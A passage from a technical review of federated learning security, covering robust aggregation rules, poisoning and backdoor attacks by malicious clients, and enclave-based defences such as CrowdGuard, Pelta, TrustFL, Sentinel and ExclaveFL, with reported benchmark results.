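Some defences need more clients than a small federation has. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so four hospitals cannot use it, and six can use it against one attacker but not two. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other two, which makes it identical to the median. If two of the four hospitals are malicious, none of the robust rules is valid.

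Even with no attacker, the rules that treated all clients equally gave less influence to whichever institution's updates were furthest from the rest. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. In the skin data it was often the largest centre, which held 53% of the images. The median gave that centre about half of an equal share of influence, and balanced accuracy (the average over lesion types) was 44.3%, compared with 49.6% under plain averaging. In the breast cancer data, Krum chose the smallest region, with 40 patients, more than four times as often as an equal share would imply, and the model's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 82 to 69.

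Weighting clients by dataset size helps a plain average but can be dangerous inside a robust rule. In the three-client example at the start, client C holds 60% of the data, so the weighted median is always C's value, whatever A and B send. The large skin centre dominated the weighted median in the same way, and when it attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Applying the weights only after trimming avoided this, and the attack itself then lowered accuracy by 3 points. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their true dataset sizes, but a malicious hospital could exaggerate its own.

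With one attacker, plain averaging lost 8.8 points of accuracy on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data, averaged over several kinds of attack. The robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 on the skin data. On the heart data, the robust rules without weights were about as accurate as plain averaging.

One of Malkani's attacks, which stayed within the spread of honest updates, produced a more worrying result than these averages. On the heart data it was the mildest attack on average. Under plain averaging it made no measurable difference to the worst-served honest hospital, but under the median that hospital lost 9.5 points. The median depends on the order of the values, which a well-placed update can change even when it barely moves their mean.

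Malkani also separated the harm done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the largest skin centre turned malicious, the rules without weights lost 11 to 13 points. Leaving that centre out of training caused a loss of 7.5 to 10.4 points, so the poisoned updates accounted for only 2.3 to 3.8. A filter that removes poisoned updates effectively can still leave a much weaker model, because it can't replace the honest data.

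The best compromise was centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point instead of discarding it. Without weights, it barely reduced performance when every client was honest. Malkani used small linear models, though, and larger networks may behave differently.

### Recent tests with more clients

In larger benchmarks, robust rules also do well against crude attacks when clients hold similar data. Zhang and colleagues list the assumptions behind 17 defences, and nearly all the defences require malicious clients to be a minority. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean were also designed for balanced IID data. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, these rules handle random noise and reversed updates well but miss attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates.

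*ProDiGy* (2025) tested several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 images with ten clients, three of them malicious. On IID data, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all kept about 80% accuracy under the worst attack. It helped that clients smoothed their updates over time and that the server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. On non-IID data, the smoothing no longer helped consistently. *ProDiGy*'s own rule, based on how close and how dissimilar updates are, performed better than the others but also lost accuracy.

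For non-IID data, *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such tests, recommends bringing honest updates closer together before aggregation. Mixing is one of several ways to do this. Another is bucketing, where the server averages small random groups of updates and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Bucketing needs many clients. Malkani calculates that four hospitals cannot use it at all, and that six can use it against one attacker but not two.

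The October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* also concludes that severely non-IID data can substantially weaken robust aggregation. It recommends testing methods that correct for non-IID data both under attack and in honest training, since a method that works in one setting may fail in the other.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found in *XFED* that poisoning got past eight defences although the attacking clients never communicated with one another.

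### Robust rules in a smart contract

A robust rule is also useful only if the server applies it. Akram, Gritti and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, replaced the server with the Secret Network, a public blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together) whose nodes run programs inside SGX enclaves. Clients send encrypted updates to a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain. Once the contract's buffer is full, the enclaves decrypt the updates and apply Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. At least two thirds of the nodes that validate transactions must agree on the result before it enters the record, so no single operator can quietly change it.

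Akram and colleagues tested the system on predicting heart arrhythmia from the records of 2,126 patients, with up to three malicious clients out of ten, and on recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, with up to five out of fifteen. The data was moderately non-IID. Krum coped best with attacks that reversed the direction of honest updates. In the hardest attack on the digit task, malicious clients copied an unusual honest client, which gave that client far too much influence. A filter can't detect these copies from their contents because they match an honest update. The trimmed mean did worst against this attack, although it still reached about 90% accuracy on the medical data.

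The enclaves made the system much faster than SABLE, an earlier design that computes the trimmed mean on encrypted values. For a digit model with 79,510 parameters and fifteen clients, the times were:

| System and rule | Aggregation time |
|---|---|
| SABLE, trimmed mean | 1,040 s |
| Smart contract, trimmed mean | 2.96 s |
| Smart contract, median | 2.61 s |
| Smart contract, Krum | 3.48 s |

Each client also needed about 4 seconds to submit its update. Compressing each parameter to 2 bits helped keep the overhead low, since a whole update then took up only 19 KB.

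The blockchain charges clients for storage, and the price rises as the buffer fills. The $N$th update costs $N$ times as much as the first, so fifteen updates cost 120 times the first fee in total. The network rejects transactions above a certain fee, and Akram and colleagues have not yet found a way around this limit for large datasets. The limit also kept them from using more expensive checks on the updates.

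The buffer also has a weakness, because it may hold updates from as few as half of the authorised clients. With fifteen clients the minimum is eight, so five malicious clients that respond quickly could be the majority in a buffer even though they are only a third of the federation. None of the three rules would protect the model in that case.

### CrowdGuard: clients examine one another's models

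Testing the model on real data can provide evidence beyond the numbers in an update. FLTrust, a defence from 2020, compares every update with one that the server trains on its own small, clean dataset, which many federations don't have.

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, use the clients' data where it is. Their system, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, looks for backdoors. Normally nobody would want to send one hospital's model to another, because the model can reveal private data. CrowdGuard sends it to an enclave on the other hospital's machine, so that the hospital can test the model without seeing it. A round works like this:

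1. Each client trains a model and sends it, encrypted, to an enclave on the server.
2. The server's enclave forwards all the models to enclaves on the clients' machines, which it has attested beforehand.
3. Each client's enclave runs every model on that client's own data and records the output of each layer of the network.
4. The enclave compares these outputs with those of the current global model and applies statistical tests for unusual differences. If it finds any, it divides the models into two groups, removes the smaller group and tests again.
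5. The enclave votes on each model. The server's enclave sorts the clients' sets of votes into two groups, keeps the larger group and adopts the most common set of votes within it.
6. The server's enclave removes the rejected models and averages the rest, or applies another rule such as the median.

The method doesn't need examples that trigger the backdoor, because learning the backdoor changes how some of the model's inner layers respond even to ordinary images, on which the model still gives normal answers. Each client uses its own model as the reference for an honest one. Attackers cannot easily tune a model to pass this test because they do not know the other clients' data.

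Rieger and colleagues' main test had 20 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Nine were malicious and tried to keep their models inconspicuous. The table shows how often the backdoor worked and how accurate the model was on ordinary images:

| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

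The median stopped the backdoor but left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. Krum selected a poisoned model. CrowdGuard removed all the poisoned models and kept all the honest ones. It did the same in nearly every other test, including one with 49 malicious clients out of 100 and one in which ten clients had no image class in common. The exception was the first round of training from a random starting model, when CrowdGuard accepted every model. The poisoned models did not implant the backdoor in that round, and CrowdGuard detected them from the next round on.

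A client took 29.5 seconds on average to check 20 models in an SGX enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a GPU. Checking takes little time compared with training. Traffic is a bigger obstacle, because the server has to send each client every other client's model. That means 380 models per round with 20 clients, and it would mean 9,900 with 100. Rieger and colleagues designed the system mainly for a few organisations with powerful machines.

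Client enclaves protect the models, but a malicious client can still produce a misleading vote by giving the genuine code in its enclave false test data. CrowdGuard relies on the honest majority to outvote such a client. It also assumes that every enclave is secure. Each client's machine holds everyone else's model, so a client that broke into its own enclave could read them all. The perfect detection rates come from two small image datasets, so they are weak evidence that CrowdGuard would work as well on hospital records or language models.

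### Pelta: hiding part of the model from the client

A malicious client can also use its copy of the model to design adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that people hardly notice but that cause the model to misclassify them. All clients have the same model, so an image that fools one copy fools the others. LexTech Institute's *Using enclaves against adversarial attacks in federated learning* (2023) gives the example of a sticker that makes self-driving cars misread a road sign. A client could also train on such images and send the server a harmful update.

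Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, propose making these images harder to produce. Their defence, Pelta, keeps the first layers of the model in a TrustZone enclave on the client's device. The most effective attacks need the gradient of the model's error with respect to the image, which shows how a change to each pixel would affect the error. If $x$ is the image, $u$ the output of the first layers and $\mathcal{L}$ the error, the chain rule gives

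$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx} = \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{T} \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{du}$$

Pelta hides the first factor, along with the parameters and intermediate values that would reveal it, but the client can still work out the second from the visible part of the model. Hiding a later layer instead would not help, because the client could still read the correct gradients of the layers before it.

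Only a small part of the model has to fit in the enclave, which matters because TrustZone may offer as little as 30 MB of memory. The tests included several vision transformers, a recent type of image model. For the largest, the hidden part was 1.34% of the model and needed about 15 MB.

Queyrut and colleagues took 1,000 images that each model classified correctly and counted how many it still classified correctly after an attack. Under the most sophisticated of the five attacks on single CIFAR-10 models, every unprotected model scored 0%. With Pelta, the largest vision transformer scored 90.6%, but two convolutional networks, an older type of model, scored only about 57%. Their first layers preserve the layout of the image, so the attacker can still get some guidance from the visible gradients. For a vision transformer paired with a convolutional network, Pelta raised accuracy from 27.2%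 to 98.8% under an attack designed for such pairs.

These results come from a simulation. The researchers withheld the hidden values from the attacker but did not run an enclave or measure its effect on speed. The simulated attacker replaced the missing layers with a crude, untrained substitute. A real attacker might train a better substitute, or might know roughly what those layers contain, because many models start from publicly available ones. Queyrut and colleagues left both possibilities for later work. Pelta does not defend against attacks that only query the model and observe its answers.

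Pelta's threat model further limits its use against poisoning, because it assumes a client that is curious but follows the training protocol. A client that breaks the protocol can mislabel its data or make up an update without needing an adversarial example.

### How many malicious clients, and who counts as a client?

The filters all depend on a limit to the number of malicious clients:

| Defence | Assumed limit | Highest share in the tests above |
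|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Under half | 45%, where the median stopped the backdoor but ruined accuracy |
| Krum | At least $2f + 3$ clients for $f$ malicious ones | 45%, where it failed |
| Smart contract of Akram and colleagues | The limit of the chosen rule | A third |
| CrowdGuard | Under half, overall and in each round | 49% |

The limit applies to each round because the rule uses only the participating clients' updates. A federation with few malicious clients can still select too many of them for one round. Rieger and colleagues discuss this risk for federations where only some clients examine the models. They find it negligible when malicious clients are rare, even with 50 examiners out of 1,000, but it grows as the malicious share approaches half.

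How realistic these shares are depends on the federation. Mouri and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a successful attack usually requires compromising about 20% of the clients. An attacker would therefore need 200,000 phones in a network of a million, but only one hospital in a federation of five.

An attacker can control a large share of the clients much more easily by creating fake ones. If anyone can join, one person can run thousands of simulated phones, so an honest majority of people no longer guarantees an honest majority of clients. This is the Sybil attack again, used here to corrupt the model rather than to breach someone's privacy. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum have no defence against it because they treat every update as coming from a separate client.

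FoolsGold is an aggregation rule that reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike over many rounds. It relies on honest clients differing from one another, so it works best on non-IID data and can wrongly reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data. In Rieger and colleagues' comparison, it detected every poisoned model but kept only 9% of the honest ones, and accuracy fell to 10%.

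Checking who the clients are is more dependable. Akram and colleagues' contract accepts updates only from clients its owner has approved, and only one from each per round. A hospital federation can easily manage a list of approved clients, although everyone then has to trust whoever keeps it. An app with millions of anonymous users has to verify devices instead. Attestation can show that a client has a genuine enclave, but it does not by itself show that twenty enclaves belong to twenty different people.

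## Can a server catch false training by repeating part of it?

Robust aggregation rules are applied only to the finished update, but an enclave can also check the client's training by repeating some of it and comparing the results. This can expose a client that made up its update to harm the model, or a free-rider, which skips the training to save effort and sends a plausible update instead.

Repeating all of the training in an enclave would usually take too long. In *GINN*, a study of training outsourced to the cloud (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), one image classifier processed about 60 images per second on an ordinary GPU and about 1.5 in an SGX enclave. Cryptographic proofs of training are even slower. Rizzini and colleagues cite 6 to 22 minutes to prove a single training step of a mid-sized image network. With spot checks, the client trains at full speed on an unprotected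 processor, and an enclave repeats only a random sample of the steps.

### Committing before the check

A client that knew in advance which steps the enclave would repeat could do those honestly and fake the rest. It therefore has to commit to all its results before the enclave chooses. A hash tree lets it do this with a single short value. For a client that takes 100 training steps, the check works like this:

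1. The client saves the model's parameters after every step and computes a hash of each saved state.
2. It hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value remains, the root. It sends the root to the enclave. Any later change to a saved state would no longer match this root.
3. The enclave picks some steps at random, for example step 37.
4. The client hands over the states before and after step 37 and the training examples for that step. It adds the neighbouring hashes that the enclave needs to recompute the root, about seven for each state.
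5. The enclave confirms that both states belong to the tree. It then repeats step 37 from the earlier state and compares its result with the later one.

The client has to keep the saved states until the check is over. For a model with 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each, 100 states take up 4 GB.

Zhang, Li and colleagues applied this approach to federated learning in TrustFL, which they presented at INFOCOM 2020 in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*. The enclave is on the client's own machine, so the training data stays there. However, *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) points out that every client needs a TEE.

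The enclave must also be able to determine which examples each step should have used. Otherwise, a client could train on a few convenient examples or resubmit results from an earlier round. TrustFL's selection changes from round to round and the enclave can recompute it, so old results fail the check because they come from the wrong examples. In GINN, the enclave sends the GPU the seeds for its random number generator, which determine the choice of examples and any random operations inside the network.

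The 2023 survey by Li and colleagues reports that TrustFL is 10 to 100 times faster than training wholly in a TEE. A rough calculation with GINN's speeds shows why. If a step takes 1 second on the GPU and 40 seconds in the enclave, 1,000 steps take 40,000 seconds in the enclave. Training on the GPU and repeating 20 of the steps in the enclave takes 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 seconds, which is about 22 times faster. With only 100 training steps, the same 20 checks make it only 4.4 times faster. Federated clients often train only briefly in each round, so they may benefit less than a company that trains one model for weeks.

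*A training-integrity privacy-preserving federated learning scheme with trusted execution environment* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2020) presents another protocol that relies on a TEE to detect participants that submit false training results.

### How many checks are enough?

If a share $p$ of the steps is false and the enclave makes $q$ independent random checks, the probability of finding at least one false step is

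$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^q$$

With 10% of the steps false and 20 checks, this gives $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A free-rider that fakes every step fails the first check. The number of checks needed rises quickly as false steps become rarer:

| Share of false steps | Checks for 99% detection | Checks for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 |

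These numbers do not depend on how long the training lasts, which is why spot checks save the most on long runs.

However, a malicious client may not need to fake 10% of its steps. Training starts from the global model and each step builds on the last, so one false step is enough to change the client's update. If one of 100 steps is false, checking 20 different steps finds it only 20% of the time. Finding it with 99% probability takes 99 checks, so the enclave might as well repeat all 100 steps.

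Asvadishirehjini and colleagues respond to this problem by limiting how much one step can change the model, so an attacker has to interfere with many steps. The GPU computes the gradient, which is the proposed change to the model, and GINN's enclave clips it to a narrow range before applying it. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, planting a backdoor took 280 false steps with a loose limit and 2,540 with a very tight one. The enclave needed to check 2.4% of the steps in the first case and 0.27% in the second. But the tight limit also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 71% to 57%. The method also requires the enclave to clip the gradient and update the model at every step, including those it doesn't check.

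A low detection rate is less of a problem if the client comes back often. With a 20% chance of detection per round, a client that cheats in every round gets four false updates through on average before the enclave catches it. A hospital federation can then exclude the client. With phones, the threat of exclusion does little to deter cheating, because a phone may take part only once.

### Making cheating unprofitable

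Zhang and Muhr (2021), in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, use far fewer checks because they assume a different kind of cheat. Their clients are economically rational, meaning they want to maximise their profit. Such a client might pretend to have more data than it does, or skip calculations to save computing costs. The enclave only has to catch cheating often enough that it loses the client money on average.

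Each client pays a deposit under a smart contract with the server and runs a monitoring program in an enclave on its own machine. The monitor checks that the client's records carry valid digital signatures, for instance from authorised medical staff, and picks the record for each round at random. It then tests the training in stages, each made up of many calculations of the same kind, such as those for all the outputs of one network layer. At each stage, the client commits to its results in a hash tree, and the monitor recomputes a few of them. If one is wrong, the server keeps the deposit and excludes the client. The server accepts only updates that the monitor has endorsed.

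If $c$ is the cost of computing a whole stage honestly and the monitor makes $k$ tests per stage, where $k$ is at least 2, Zhang and Muhr prove that honesty pays when the deposit $d$ satisfies

$$d \geq \frac{c}{1 - e^{-(k-1)}}$$

Two tests therefore require a deposit of about $1.58c$. With that deposit, a client can expect to lose more than it saves, whether it fakes half the calculations in a stage or one in 1,000. Faking half saves $0.5c$, but two tests catch the client about 75% of the time, so it can expect to lose about $1.19c$ of its deposit. Faking one in 1,000 saves $0.001c$, and although the tests catch the client only 0.2% of the time, its expected loss is still about $0.003c$.

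The second client gets away with its false result 99.8% of the time, so this kind of deterrence may not stop someone who wants to damage the model. Such a client may be willing to risk a deposit worth less than two stages of computation. Excluding a client that is caught adds to the penalty, but only if it cannot return under a new name.

Zhang and Muhr timed single network layers on a six-core desktop processor. These are the results for the largest convolutional inputs and fully connected layers they tested, in milliseconds. The forward pass computes a layer's outputs and the backward pass computes its gradients:

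| Layer and pass | No protection | Wholly in SGX | Spot checks: work outside the enclave | Spot checks: work inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, forward | 74.2 | 76.9 | 84.8 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional, backward | 112.4 | 223.5 | 173.5 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected, forward | 191.7 | 1,600.4 | 249.1 | 0.06 |
| Fully connected, backward | 80.9 | 1,461.1 | 503.4 | 0.15 |

The enclave has almost no work left, but the client spends considerable time building hash trees. Running the whole layer in the enclave would have been faster for the convolutional forward pass. The slowdown is worse for small layers, with the backward pass for a 16-by-16 input taking about 25 times as long as without protection. Zhang and Muhr argue that the trade is still worthwhile because work outside the enclave takes fewer resources and is easier to spread over several processors.

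### Moving the checks to the server

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a TEE on every client. According to Rizzini and colleagues, an enclave on the server repeats randomly sampled epochs (full passes through a client's training data). If the result does not match the client's update, the server rejects the update before aggregation.

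The enclave sends the linear operations, which make up most of the computation, to a GPU in the same machine and runs the non-linear ones itself. Li, Chen and colleagues report that this made checking more than 13 times faster than earlier methods that retrain on samples in a TEE.

The server now has to do the checking, though. Rizzini and colleagues list a checking time of 21.4 seconds per client per round for VGG19, a fairly large image network, on CIFAR-10. At that rate, one machine could check ten hospitals in under four minutes but would need nearly six hours for 1,000 phones.

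Repeating part of the training also weakens privacy, because clients must send the server's enclave the examples it needs. Private data then leaves the client's device, as it does in Google's newer system. Someone who breaks into the enclave may find patients' records as well as model updates.

An enclave that relies on an untrusted GPU for matrix multiplication also needs a fast way to check the results. GINN can use Freivalds' algorithm for this. To test whether $AB = C$, the enclave picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, whereas computing $AB$ the ordinary way takes a billion. A wrong product can pass by chance, but repeating the test with new vectors makes this very unlikely. In GINN's ImageNet tests, the algorithm roughly doubled the enclave's speed on VGG networks but increased it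 by only about 20% on ResNets.

### When honest results differ

An honest client can fail a check that requires exactly the same numbers. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of operations matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4, and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. GPUs and ordinary processors often add in different orders. Guo and colleagues cite such variation as one reason why even repeating an entire training run might not reproduce the model.

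Hashes make the problem worse, because even a tiny difference in a model's parameters produces a completely different hash. The enclave therefore has to compare the parameters themselves and allow small differences.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much tolerance is safe when a single company trains with differential privacy on an untrusted GPU and an enclave on the main processor checks random steps. When the GPU was honest, its results differed only slightly from the enclave's in most steps, but in a few the difference was about ten times larger than usual. A strict tolerance would stop honest training at one of those steps, while a loose one would let a dishonest GPU introduce a small error in every step, and the errors could add up.

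The enclave keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops the training when the total exceeds a set limit. If one difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the step at higher precision to check whether rounding can explain it. In fine-tuning language models, the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary GPU training with differential privacy. Training entirely in the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training on the GPU.

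Ge and colleagues accept that a few false steps may go unnoticed. In their tests, a company that falsified 50 steps to raise its model's accuracy gained less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and about 2.3 points on the sixth. These results are weak evidence about backdoors, which need not change overall accuracy. In the worst case they analysed, where false steps repeatedly expose the same person's data, even rare cheating could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

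Another remedy is to remove the differences instead of tolerating them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* builds on training at high precision and regularly rounding to a lower one, so that small discrepancies disappear. Rounding alone fails when two results are on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 2.499 rounds to 2 and 2.501 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded certain values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

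### Correct training on bad data

Even a perfect check of every step would approve an update that a client computed correctly from mislabelled data, as attested training would. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the data comes from honest users. With Zhang and Muhr's signed records, a client cannot invent patients without a valid signature, but the authorised signer can still make a mistake or lie.

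*Integrity Verifiable Privacy-preserving Federated Learning for Healthcare-IoT* (Li and Yu, 2024) describes IV-FED, a system that checks the training and the data separately. It checks the training with an accumulator, a short cryptographic value that represents a set of items and can be used to prove that an item belongs to the set. The server can then verify a client's work without repeating all of it. A second mechanism uses small adversarial changes to the inputs to look for poisoned data. It has to distinguish poisoned records from rare but genuine ones, much as robust aggregation rules must distinguish malicious updates from unusual honest ones when the data is non-IID.

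## Can a client's hardware vouch for the whole training run?

A spot check like TrustFL's repeats only a sample of the training steps, so a single false step can go undetected. Alternatively, the client's hardware can produce signed evidence about the whole run, and the server can check that evidence without repeating any training.

Ordinary remote attestation cannot verify a whole training run, because it describes an enclave only at the moment it starts. Suppose client A, a hospital with 100 patient records, starts the approved training program and sends the server a valid report. The report would be the same whether the program then used all 100 records or only 20. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of VerifiableFL, explains that start-up reports usually leave out the training data, which may not be available yet. To connect such a report with a finished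 model, an auditor would have to rerun the program and check whether it produced the same model. Runtime attestation instead provides signed statements about what the program did while it ran.

One option is to do all the training in an enclave. *SecFL* (2021) encrypts the training code and data, runs both local training and aggregation in enclaves, and checks that nobody has modified the code or input data. Full-scale training in an enclave is often impractical, as Ge and colleagues note, so SecureFL and Sentinel put much less inside the client's TEE. ExclaveFL relies on newer hardware that can protect a whole virtual machine together with its GPU.

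### SecureFL: the last layers only

*SecureFL* (Kuznetsov, Chen and Zhao, 2021) splits each client's model between TrustZone's normal and trusted worlds. Devices typically reserve only 3 to 5 MB of memory for the trusted world, so the model's first layers train in the normal world. A second training program in the trusted world takes their output and trains the last layers.

Attestation takes place before training. Each client checks the server's enclave, and that enclave then checks every client's TEE on behalf of the others. With 100 clients, this takes 200 checks, compared with 9,900 if every client checked every other one.

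SecureFL is mainly meant to protect privacy by stopping membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model to find out whether its training data included a particular record. The model's last layers are especially useful for this attack. In earlier work that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, protecting only the last layer of one image model cut the attack's success from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The protection added 0.58% to the running time for a single model, 14% with ten Raspberry Pi computers and 23.6% with 100 emulated clients.

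SecureFL is weak evidence of honest training because it assumes that clients run its software honestly and are only curious about one another's data. A dishonest client could change the layers in the normal world, and a start-up report on the trusted world would not reveal the change.

### Sentinel: a recorder beside the training program

Sentinel leaves all the training outside the TEE and uses TrustZone only to record it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed it for devices such as drones and remote sensors that an enemy might break into. A round works like this:

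1. Before training begins, the organisation running the federation adds instructions to the training program that report its progress and its use of important variables.
2. The server sends each client the global model and a nonce, to prevent the reuse of old reports.
3. The client trains the model. A recorder in TrustZone logs the program's control flow, which is the order in which its parts run, including jumps, function calls and returns.
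4. The recorder also monitors the important variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset become read-only before training starts. The model's parameters, gradients and error have to change during training, so the recorder logs which operations change them.
5. The TEE signs the logs together with the update and the nonce, and the client sends everything to the server.
6. The server checks the signature and compares the logs with what correct training would produce. For example, only the optimiser, the routine that applies gradients to the model, may change the parameters. The server discards the update if anything is wrong and averages the rest.

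The signature in step 5 is

$$\sigma_i = \text{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(H(CF_i,\; CV_i,\; \delta_i,\; ch_i)\big)$$

where $CF_i$ is client $i$'s control-flow log, $CV_i$ its log of important variables, $\delta_i$ its update and $ch_i$ its nonce. Because the signature covers the update, a client cannot attach a valid log to a different update.

Some earlier control-flow attestation systems send only a hash of the log. Zhang and colleagues send the log itself, because training repeats the same few routines in a predictable order and the server can compare them directly.

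Sentinel checks whether a client followed the training procedure, so unlike a robust aggregation rule, it doesn't reject an update for being unusual. Non-IID data therefore doesn't cause false alarms. For example, a children's hospital among general hospitals passes as long as it follows the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with 100 simulated clients on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In the non-IID tests, each client had images from only half of the classes. Some attacks diverted the training program to a malicious optimiser, while others left the program's control flow alone and replaced the honest values with harmful ones. These are the results for backdoor attacks on non-IID CIFAR-10 data:

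| Defence | Diverted program: backdoor success | Diverted program: accuracy | Replaced values: backdoor success | Replaced values: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.5% | 63.5% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| Krum | 99.9% | 45.0% | 99.9% | 45.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 63.0% | 93.0% | 63.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.0% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| FLTrust | 28.3% | 64.0% | 26.5% | 63.2% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 64.5% | 0% | 63.0% |

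Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all did worse than plain averaging. Krum's result is unsurprising because the attacks build on earlier ones designed to evade it. Sentinel kept the backdoor success rate at 0% in all eight combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack.

Sentinel's advantage was smaller against attacks that only tried to lower accuracy. When clients with IID CIFAR-10 data diverted the program, the model reached 67.2% accuracy with Sentinel and 68.5% with the median. On non-IID data, it reached 64.8% with Sentinel and 58.0% with the median.

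The 0% figures come only from attacks that break the rules the recorder monitors. Diverting the program changes its control flow, and replacing the update changes a monitored variable in a forbidden way. The tests therefore show that the recorder and the server's checks catch the violations they were built to catch, but do not show whether they would catch an attack that follows the expected control flow and obeys all the rules on variables.

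Sentinel also relies on part of the software on the client's device being intact, including the privileged code that manages memory protection. That assumption is reasonable if an outsider has broken into an application on the device, but less reasonable if the client is a dishonest hospital, which could use administrator rights on its own machines to tamper with that code. Sentinel also does not protect against most physical attacks.

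### What the recorder costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, small single-board machines with Arm processors. Training took between 8.7% and 20% longer with the recorder, and memory use rose by less than 1%. These are the results for one pass through 256 training examples:

| Model and task | Without recorder | With recorder | Size of logs | Server's checking time |
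|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 images | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 images | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
| LSTM (a network for sequences), film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |

At 6.2 milliseconds per client, a server could check 1,000 clients in about six seconds, while the server-side spot checks described earlier would take nearly six hours. The two tests used different models and machines, but those differences can't explain such a large gap.

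Log size may become a problem, since it roughly doubled each time the number of examples doubled. If this continues, one pass through 25,600 examples with MobileNetV3-Small would produce about 12 MB of logs, and several passes would multiply that. The measurements stop at 256 examples, so they are weak evidence about clients with large datasets.

### Exclaves: integrity without secrecy

ExclaveFL provides evidence about the data that moves between steps, while Sentinel tracks control flow, the path a program takes through its code. Guo and colleagues argue that control flow alone cannot establish where a model came from, because two training runs with identical control flow can produce different models. Sentinel partly addresses this problem by also logging important variables.

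ExclaveFL also assumes a stronger attacker, a dishonest participant that may control its machine's operating system and hypervisor and even read its own enclave's memory through a side channel. Such reads seriously undermine ordinary attested connections because the enclave holds a secret session key. A client that extracted the key could send any update it liked, and the server would still accept the update as coming from the enclave.

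Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, a protected environment that guarantees integrity but not confidentiality. As in a TEE, outside software cannot change the code or data inside. The only secret, the key that signs the reports, stays in a separate security processor, so reading an exclave's memory doesn't help an attacker forge reports.

Each step of federated learning runs in an exclave and produces a signed record with three parts: a measurement of the code, hashes of the inputs and hashes of the outputs. For client A, one round might produce these records:

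| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Client A trains | Global model G7, dataset D | Update U |
| Client A adds privacy noise | U | Noisy update N |
| Server aggregates | N and the other clients' noisy updates | Combined change M |
| Server updates the model | M and G7 | Global model G8 |

An auditor links the records into a graph. Record $y$ depends on record $x$ if at least one output of $x$ is also an input of $y$:

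$$E = \{(y, x) : \text{in}(y) \cap \text{out}(x) \neq \varnothing\}$$

In an honest run, every link is present and the graph has the agreed shape. Cheating leaves traces in it:

- If client A sends a made-up update, its hash matches no recorded output, so a link is missing.
- If client A skips the privacy noise, the server's record lists U instead of N, and the graph runs straight from training to aggregation.
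- If the server ignores client C, the aggregation record has too few inputs.
- If client A changes its dataset between rounds, the hash of D changes.
- If anyone alters a program, its measurement is no longer on the auditor's list.

The auditor can be a participant, a regulator or someone who wants to use the finished model. The auditor doesn't need to see the training data, because the records contain only hashes. Client A stores its dataset on a disk protected by a hash tree, and the exclave checks each block against the tree as it reads it. The root of the tree, combined with a random value, is a commitment to the whole dataset.

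The service that stores the records doesn't have to be trusted either, because it cannot alter a signed record without invalidating the signature or withhold one without leaving a gap in the graph. Checking the records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage in a test with synthetic records.

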